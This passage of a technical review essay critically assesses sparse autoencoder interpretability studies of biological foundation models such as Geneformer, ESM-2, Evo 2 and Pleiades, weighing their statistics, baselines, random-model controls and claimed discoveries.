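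She compared the SAEs with three older methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) find directions, all at right angles, along which the data vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. The table gives the highest correlations between the directions each method found and the hidden variables:

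| Method | Final activity of programmes | Activity after the batch effect | Original activity | Batch effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| ICA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| SVD | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| SAE | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

The SAEs did about as well as the best older method on final activities and the batch effect, and worst on the original activities. Schuster concludes that individual features don't represent the original causes and that SAEs have no significant advantage over the baselines in recovering known variables. She also writes that SAEs recovered the final activities "nearly perfectly", especially with larger dictionaries. The table doesn't support this, since it gives a correlation of 0.74, which accounts for only about 55% of the variance. That correlation is an average over four dictionary sizes with a standard error of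 0.02, so the larger dictionaries can't have done much better in this test.

No method could have recovered the original activities well, because a programme's original activity doesn't affect the counts in cell types that switch the programme off. An ideal method would get the activity exactly right in the 30% of cells where a programme is on and guess the average elsewhere, so its correlation with the truth would be √0.3, or about 0.55. ICA's correlation of 0.50 is close to that limit, while the SAEs' 0.19 is far below it.

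The SAEs may have had their clearest advantage on a variable left out of the table above, the pattern of programmes that each cell type switches on. Their correlation was −0.54, compared with −0.12, 0.02 and −0.09 for PCA, ICA and SVD. Schuster presumably chose the largest value regardless of sign, since the highest correlation among thousands of features could hardly be negative.

The simulation also favours the older methods, because 100 programmes can all be represented at right angles to each other in 150 dimensions. The autoencoder therefore didn't need superposition, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

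Schuster thinks the SAE's main advantages are finding unknown features and steering the model. Researchers can also steer without an SAE, by moving an embedding along a principal component. To support the claim about finding features, she reports that features recovered 75–95% of the connections between programmes and genes, depending on the threshold. But at the loosest threshold, a feature was linked to at least 70% of all genes, so it would cover about 70% of any programme's genes by chance. The test would be better if it counted false connections as well as missed ones.

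In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on simulated data with superposition. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other types of SAE recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

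An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while finding almost none of the true directions. This matters for Evo 2, because Goodfire used a BatchTopK SAE, and for cell models, where the rare directions could include rare cell types. However, the simulation is harder than the real task in one respect, because it has one active direction for every five dimensions, while Kendiukhov allowed one for every 36 in Geneformer.

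### Are the features "invisible to SVD"?

Kendiukhov claims that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are "invisible to SVD" and takes this to confirm "massive superposition". In each layer, he compared the directions of the roughly 4,600 live features with the top 50 SVD axes. A feature counted as visible if its cosine with any one axis was above 0.7. Only 189 of the 82,525 features passed, with at most 41 in any one layer.

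Almost any dictionary of this size would give a similar result. If the features were at right angles to each other, their squared cosines with one axis could add up to at most 1. A cosine of 0.7 has a square of 0.49, so at most two features could reach 0.7 with any one axis. Fifty axes could therefore match at most 100 features, and at least 97.8% of a 4,608-feature dictionary would be "invisible" whatever Geneformer had learned.

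Real features aren't exactly at right angles, so a tight cluster of them around one axis could exceed this limit. But such clusters must be uncommon, because the average overlap between features in the atlas is only 0.033–0.040, not far above the 0.024 expected for random directions in 1,152 dimensions.

A feature can also fail the test even when it is entirely a combination of the 50 axes. For example, an equal mixture of four axes has a cosine of 0.5 with each, yet those four axes describe it completely. A better measure would be the share of each feature's squared length that lies within the space spanned by the top 50 axes. Researchers could compare this share with the about 4% expected for random directions.

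Kendiukhov reports that the SAEs explain 77–85% of the variance, compared with 31–38% for the 50 SVD axes. But an SAE can use a different 32 of its thousands of directions for every gene in every cell, while SVD uses the same 50 throughout. The gap shows that a flexible dictionary compresses the embeddings well. Such compression is useful but doesn't require superposition.

He also reports that 98.7% of the matched biological terms appear only in the "invisible" features. This is almost inevitable, because those features make up 99.8% of the atlas. More interestingly, 52.5% of the invisible features have a label, compared with 14.3% of the features near an axis, although that 14.3% is only 27 features. Applying the enrichment test to the genes at both ends of each SVD axis would compare the two methods directly.

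His figure of more than 70 features per dimension isn't good evidence for superposition either, because it depends on the dictionary size he chose and the number of layers. He could test for superposition by training the same SAE on random vectors with the same averages and correlations as Geneformer's embeddings. These vectors would have the same SVD axes but no sparse features. If the SAE explained as much variance in them and kept as many live features, neither figure would be evidence of superposition.

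### What survives in a random network?

The clearest random-weight control in biology is InterPLM's shuffled ESM-2. None of its SAE features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, while thousands of the trained model's features did. Simon and Zou chose the trained model's SAEs from 20 training runs per layer and the shuffled model's from six, which gave the trained model more chances, but this can hardly explain so large a gap.

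Experiments on language models, however, seem to show that an untrained model can give a similar result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. Another language model described a sample of the features, then used each description to judge which marked words activated the feature. In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random-weight copies often scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained models.

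The two results are compatible because they depend on different kinds of label. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, whereas features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers. A feature in an untrained model can therefore be accurately described as "active on the word *lion*". The amino acid features in the shuffled ESM-2 are of the same kind and would probably also have scored well on a description test. Swiss-Prot concepts such as zinc fingers depend on several residues, so they are a stricter test. Trained models also did clearly better than random ones in an earlier study of chess, where useful concepts involve the positions of several pieces.

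An untrained-model control is even more important for Geneformer and scGPT than for protein models, because a random network could produce biologically meaningful gene lists. In an untrained Geneformer, attention would still mix the vectors of all the genes in a cell. Dividing cells express many of the same genes, so this mixing could shift all their vectors in a similar direction. A feature for that shift would be active on every gene in a dividing cell. Kendiukhov ranks genes by average activation, and CDK1 appears mostly in dividing cells, so CDK1 and similar genes would rank near the top. The feature would then get a cell-division label because of co-expression in the data, even though Geneformer had not been trained.

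Heap and colleagues also tested models that kept the trained starting vector for each token but had random weights in every layer. The same test on Geneformer would separate what the model has learned about individual genes from what its layers compute. The share of labelled features in the atlas is highest after the first layer, at 59%, so the starting vectors may account for many of the labels.

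A different control randomises part of the SAE instead of the model. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of their SAEs at random values, then trained the rest on embeddings from Google's language model Gemma 2. These partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones in variance explained (0.79 against 0.85), in the quality of feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and in finding known concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72). They did slightly better at changing one fact without affecting others (0.73 against 0.72).

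The restricted SAEs were only partly random. One version let each feature's direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point and put no limits on the encoder's training. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a feature that moves this far can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction. These SAEs could therefore learn a good deal about the embeddings, but their features would only roughly match the directions the model uses. This mismatch doesn't lower the usual scores much, and the same may be true of enrichment tests on gene lists. An easy test would be to restrict the directions of a Geneformer SAE in the same way and label its features.

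### Would a second run find the same features?

Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings in the same order can still learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for a small language model and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features.

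Features overlapped less between SAEs with larger dictionaries and more after longer training, and TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU ones. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had accurate descriptions, so an interpretable feature isn't necessarily reproducible.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, so the features that rarely reappear may matter little to the model.

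The unstable features also covered much the same region of the embedding space in every run. This could happen with the cell cycle, for example. If cells lie on a circle, one SAE might cover it with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. Each direction is then 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other SAE, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match even though both SAEs have found the same circle. In a case like this, researchers should compare the planes spanned by the two sets of features, and then look for the curve.

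The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the embeddings nearly as well but shared only 2% of the reference's features. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. Even two SAEs trained on the full data might share well under 100% of their features, so the shortfall may not be entirely due to missing data.

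Kendiukhov used a million gene positions per layer, or about 220 for each feature in the dictionary. The smallest of these language-model runs used about 300 per feature. Geneformer may need less data because gene lists are less varied than text, but the atlas's good reconstruction can't show that its individual features are reproducible. Training one layer again from a different random start would test this directly.

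When Schuster repeated her training on bone marrow cells, she compared only the numbers of local, global and dead features across runs. These numbers were stable, but two runs could each have about 914 local features and share no directions. Matching the directions between runs would take little extra work, and biologists could then prioritize features that appear in every run.

### Do features beat linear probes?

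A researcher who already has labelled examples of a concept can train a linear probe on the embeddings without using an SAE. SAE features are calculated from the embedding, so they can't contain information that the embedding lacks, and they lose whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. They could still help when labels are scarce. If one feature tracks zinc binding, a few labelled examples may be enough to identify it, whereas training a probe means fitting hundreds or thousands of weights.

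In practice the benefit has been small. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches with language models on 113 classification datasets, including versions with few examples, unbalanced classes or incorrect labels. The features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results.

The biological results look similar. Claye and colleagues identified cell types equally well from features and from scGPT's coordinates. Evo 2's prophage feature did slightly worse than a trained classifier. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that features predicted the melting temperature of nanobodies (small antibody fragments) without losing accuracy.

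The nanobody study is a favourable case for the SAE, because the embeddings came from a model already trained to predict melting temperature. An SAE that doesn't improve accuracy is still useful if its features make the prediction easier to understand. The features associated with high melting temperatures marked disulfide bonds, other residues known to stabilise nanobodies, and some new candidates, but experts had to work out these meanings manually. It would be simpler to apply the original predictor to each residue's embedding and see which residues raise the predicted temperature. If that picked out the same candidates, the SAE would have added little.

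### Do cell models beat simple baselines?

Kedzierska and colleagues found that Geneformer and scGPT, used without further training, were usually worse at separating known cell types than scVI, Harmony (a method for correcting batch effects), or even a selection of the genes that vary most between cells. Geneformer's embeddings also tended to group cells by batch. The embeddings could still have a clear cell-type direction, because grouping depends on distances in the whole space, and a strong batch effect can hide a smaller signal that a probe would find.

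In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines for predicting the effects of genetic perturbations. For two genes perturbed together, one baseline just adds their separate effects. If perturbing gene A raises a third gene's expression by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale and perturbing gene B lowers it by 0.4, the baseline predicts that perturbing both raises it by 0.6. None of the models beat this baseline, even though it assumes that the genes never interact.

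They also used the models' gene embeddings in a simple linear predictor. Embeddings learned from large collections of unperturbed cells improved predictions only slightly over random ones, while embeddings learned from perturbation data improved them more. This fits the view that co-expression alone is a poor predictor of what a gene controls.

Valence Labs claims that TxPert does better than adding separate effects, which directly challenges the first result, but Valence Labs developed the model. The comparison also depends on how predictions are scored. Most genes barely respond to a given perturbation, so averaging the score over all genes favors predictions of little change and may hide a model's success on the few genes that change a lot.

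A model that predicts less accurately than a simple baseline can still have interpretable features, because storing which genes are active together is enough to produce features for cell division or the interferon response. But if the model predicts the combined effect of two genes no better than adding their separate effects does, researchers are unlikely to find features in it that represent how genes interact. They would have a better chance with a model that beats this additive baseline in independent tests, particularly on pairs whose combined effect differs from the sum.

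## Has interpretation led to new biology or better predictions?

Interpreting a biological model can recover known biology, fill a gap in a database, make predictions more accurate or easier to understand, or lead to a new finding that an experiment then confirms. In an example of the last kind, researchers used Geneformer to simulate deleting genes and identified a transcription factor that laboratory experiments showed heart muscle cells need. But they did not have to work out what any of the model's features meant.

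For protein models, recovering known biology has been by far the most common outcome. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), a review preprint by Hunklinger and Ferruz, describes five roles for explanation methods:

- An Evaluator checks whether a model has learned patterns that biologists already know.
- A Multitasker uses those patterns to label new proteins.
- An Engineer makes the model cheaper to run.
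- A Coach improves its output.
- A Teacher extracts general biological rules.

Hunklinger and Ferruz found that only the Evaluator role was widely adopted. They list no study in the Teacher role and call the method it would need "unclear".

The preprint's one example of a Coach is an experiment by Parsan and colleagues, who increased the activation of a feature for hydrophobic residues in ESM-2 and passed the altered embeddings to ESMFold. The surface exposure of the predicted protein changed as expected, while its overall structure held. Nobody made the protein to test the prediction. The preprint dates from June 2025, so it doesn't cover the later MotifAE or Biohub's SAEs for ESMC.

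### Missing labels and candidate motifs

Simon and Zou used a feature for the Nudix box to find a label that was missing from Swiss-Prot but already in InterPro.

Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, looked for motifs more systematically. A motif usually spans several neighbouring residues, so their preprint adds a term to the SAE's loss that favours features that stay active along the chain:

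loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.4 × ‖z‖₁ + 0.4 × smoothness

The smoothness term compares each residue's activations with those of each of the next three residues and penalizes roughly the smallest of the three differences. A feature active on every second residue therefore adds no extra penalty, which suits strands, where alternate residues face the same way.

In MotifAE, the penalty for an activation on one isolated residue is about 0.8 per unit of strength, 0.4 for sparsity and 0.4 for smoothness. That is close to the 0.85 in the standard SAE that Hou and colleagues trained for comparison. In a long run of residues with equal activation, the penalty for each one is only about 0.4, so MotifAE in effect penalizes features that continue along the chain half as much as isolated ones.

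Both SAEs had 40,960 features and used the last layer of an ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters. Hou and colleagues tested them on 270 short functional motifs from ELM, a curated database. For each motif, they found the feature that best distinguished residues inside it from residues outside. The median AUC was 0.88 for MotifAE and 0.80 for the standard SAE.

Some of this is luck, because they seem to have chosen the best feature on the same proteins they used to score it. If 40,960 features had random values at every residue, the best would score above 0.75 on a motif with only 20 labelled residues, the smallest number they allowed. Most real features are zero almost everywhere, which makes chance matches less likely, and both SAEs had the same number of features to choose from. But MotifAE's activations come in runs, as motifs do, so a chance overlap would cover more of the motif. Shifting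 the labels along the chain, as the Boltz-1 study did, would show how much of the gain chance overlap explains.

A high score also doesn't mean a feature is specific to the motif. One feature matched 17 motifs, all at the end of the protein chain. It was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif there, but also in 39% of randomly chosen proteins.

These matches recover known motifs. The possible discoveries are among the 6,421 features that are active on stretches of 5 to 30 residues. Hou and colleagues aligned the stretches for each feature to get a typical sequence, such as "LPLP" or "RRHRR", and suggest that some of these sequences may be unknown motifs. About 400 of the features respond almost entirely to one amino acid, so they are poor candidates. The others still need experiments, such as testing whether mutating the pattern stops a protein from binding its partner.

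### Predicting which mutations stabilise a protein

ESM-2 can score a mutation without any training on experimental data:

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

A low score means that the new amino acid rarely appears in that context in natural proteins. It might make the protein unstable, or it might disrupt binding or catalysis. Hou and colleagues tried to isolate stability by giving each MotifAE feature a switch. The SAE leaves out any feature that is switched off when it rebuilds the embedding, and ESM-2's final step then calculates new probabilities. They trained only the switches, so that the scores would rank mutations by their measured effect on stability.

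Hou and colleagues split 412 small protein domains into 285 for training and validation and 127 for testing, using a 30% identity threshold to keep related sequences on the same side. With 1,404 features left on, the median rank correlation with experiment was 0.61 on both the training and test domains. Ordinary ESM-2 scored 0.43 across all 412.

This is a real improvement in prediction, and the careful split makes it unlikely that the switches merely memorised the training domains. But the improvement may come from the stability data rather than the SAE, because ESM-2 had never received any such data. A fairer baseline would use the same 285 domains to adjust ESM-2's ordinary coordinates. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that standard conservation scores match or beat the best single feature on a related task, identifying the residues most sensitive to mutation.

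The selected features tend to be active on buried residues, which fits the known importance of a protein's core. Hou and colleagues also used the features to redesign proteins, and giving them more weight produced more designs with improved stability. They judged stability by running FoldX, a program that estimates folding energy, on predicted structures, and did not make any of the proteins in the laboratory.

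The study of nanobody heat stability, published in *Bioinformatics* in September 2026, uses much less data. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga had 522 nanobodies for training, 95 for validation and 147 for testing. They predicted melting temperature with a linear model, either from the average embedding of the smallest ESM-2 or from 10,240 SAE features. The table gives the rank correlation with measured temperatures in the test set:

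| ESM-2 model | Original embedding | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained further | 0.695 | 0.739 |
| Fine-tuned on melting temperatures | 0.780 | 0.787 |

Fine-tuning reduced the typical error from 7.7 to 6.7 °C. Adding the SAE to the fine-tuned model made almost no difference. The gain without fine-tuning was larger, at 0.044, but the 95% interval for the score of 0.780 runs from 0.689 to 0.849, so the test set is too small to establish a difference of that size. Some test nanobodies were also more than 80% identical to a training sequence. The researchers checked that the main features behaved similarly on closer and more distant sequences, but this doesn't show how accurate the predictions are on the distant ones.

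The SAE therefore contributed transparency here. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* also reports a check of the residues the SAE highlighted. The researchers simulated nine mutations with a physics-based method that calculates changes in folding energy. The simulation and the feature-based model predicted the same direction of effect for eight of the nine.

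The simulation and the feature-based model agree poorly on the size of the effects. Among three neighbouring positions in one nanobody, the simulation favoured placing a methionine at position 41, where the feature was active, but the feature-based model predicted almost twice the benefit at position 42. The simulated gain at position 41 was 8.9 kilocalories per mole, which is implausibly large because the folded state of a small protein is typically only 5 to 15 kilocalories per mole more stable than the unfolded state. Making the nine mutants and measuring their melting temperatures would be a much better test.

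### Predicting what an enzyme does

In a preprint, Hu and colleagues used SAE features from Biohub's ESMC to predict the type of reaction an enzyme catalyses. They randomly split 4,868 bacterial and archaeal enzymes within each of 161 reaction classes, using 3,894 for training and 974 for testing. They compared a linear classifier trained on the features with two simpler methods: the same kind of classifier trained on three-residue fragments of the sequence, and BLASTp, a standard search program, which they used to find similar training proteins and copy their labels.

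| Method | Correct on first guess (%) | Correct within five guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-residue fragments | 57.3 | 68.8 |
| BLASTp | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| Features, on or off | 78.9 | 88.5 |
| Features, with strengths | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Both sets of features | 85.6 | 90.5 |

The best feature-based classifier is five percentage points more accurate than BLASTp on the first guess. Most of BLASTp's errors are among the 123 test proteins for which it found no match, which count as wrong. When it did find a match, its first guess was correct 92% of the time. The sensible comparison is with running BLASTp first and using the features only when it finds no match. Based on the preprint's figures, this approach would be correct within five guesses for 90.5% of the proteins, the same as using the best features alone.

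The random split also leaves relatives of the test proteins in the training set. In a harder test, Hu and colleagues removed one reaction class at a time and had the classifier assign the removed enzymes to one of seven broad groups. The classifier was correct for 47.7% of them using the features, compared with 26.6% using fragments and 14.3% for guessing. This is better evidence that the features generalise. However, the study did not include a classifier trained on ESMC's ordinary embeddings, so its results don't show whether the SAE raised or lowered accuracy.

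Some of the numbers also need checking. Hu and colleagues group the test proteins by similarity to the training set and report the accuracy for each group. For the on-or-off features, the average accuracy within five guesses, weighted by group size, is about 70%, but the overall figure is 88.5%.

The features do make the predictions easier to inspect. The most informative feature for identifying hydrolases, enzymes that use water to break bonds, has a description that matches a well-known catalytic site. But this feature alone removes only about 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase, so an accurate explanation of a prediction would have to include many features.

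The preprint also lists 169,859 groups of uncharacterised proteins as possible enzymes. Hu and colleagues selected them without using the SAE features, by searching for words such as "kinase" in the names of the proteins' existing domain annotations from another database, Pfam. The candidates therefore aren't discoveries made by interpretation, and nobody has tested them.

### Filtering errors in a genome

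A structural variant is a large difference between a person's genome and the reference genome, such as a deletion of 50 letters or more. Programs that detect these variants also report some that don't exist. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026), a preprint, compares ways of removing these false reports. It uses 50,795 insertions and deletions that one program, Sniffles2, reported for two well-studied people. A public benchmark confirms 44,842 of them.

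| Method | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Sniffles2, without further filtering | 93.8 |
| Random forest on 15 simple measurements | 95.7 |
| Image-recognition network | 95.9 |
| Evo 2 features, counting those typical of errors | 91.1 |
| Evo 2 features, best neural network | 92.4 |

The random forest, a standard classifier, removed 47% of the false variants in the test set and only 1.6% of the true ones. The Evo 2 features gave a lower F1 score than keeping every variant would. Kalra and colleagues tested the features on a smaller dataset, with variants from only one version of the reference genome, but this doesn't explain the result, because keeping every variant in that dataset would still give an F1 of about 93.5%.

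A better explanation is that Evo 2 received only 1,000-letter windows of the reference genome around each variant, so it had no information about the person's own DNA. The random forest's most useful measurement was the number of sequencing reads that supported the variant, which cannot be inferred from the reference genome. The experiment is therefore a poor test of Evo 2, but it does give reason for caution about using its features for this purpose.

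Kalra and colleagues value the SAE for its interpretable features. One feature activates on deletions of Alu elements, repeats of about 300 letters scattered through the human genome. The researchers checked the deletions that activated it against an existing annotation database and found that 98.7% overlapped an Alu element. The feature recovers known biology.

### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

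The best candidate for a new finding comes from Goodfire's work on Pleiades, a model built by Prima Mente. Pleiades takes as input the sequences of short DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood, along with the fragments' methyl groups, chemical marks that help control genes. Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades embeddings to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease.

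In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire researchers trained an SAE on the model's last layer and calculated which features most affected the classifier. Nine features accounted for most of the effect, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

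They then tested the idea without Pleiades. From seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, they had 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data. A simple classifier using these 11 went on to a second cohort of 25 people:

| Measurements used | AUC in the second cohort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
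| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is the right way to use interpretation. The researchers took a simple hypothesis from the SAE and tested it on new people with a method that doesn't depend on the SAE. The result is still very uncertain, because the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than methylation, and because Goodfire did the test itself.

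Even a replicated signal might not come from the disease. If patients' blood samples sat longer before processing, for example, more white blood cells would burst and release long pieces of DNA. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect such a confounder and that establishing a biological mechanism would take experiments. The classifier performed at about chance on people with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which is evidence against the signal being a general sign of neurodegeneration but doesn't rule out a problem with sample handling.

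Goodfire also presents a manifold as supporting evidence, but it adds little to the case for a biomarker. When Goodfire's researchers reduced the embeddings to three dimensions with PCA, fragment length followed a U-shaped curve. They report unusual curvature at 167 letters, the length of DNA associated with one nucleosome, the protein spool around which cells wind DNA. However, PCA often bends a gradual variable into a U, and the post describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.

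GEN, a biotechnology news site, reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success, or 97% when combined with protein markers. Those figures describe the full model, so they don't confirm that fragment length is what matters. Goodfire says that validation in larger cohorts is under way. The validation would be most convincing if another group ran it, with blood from patients and healthy people collected and processed in the same way.
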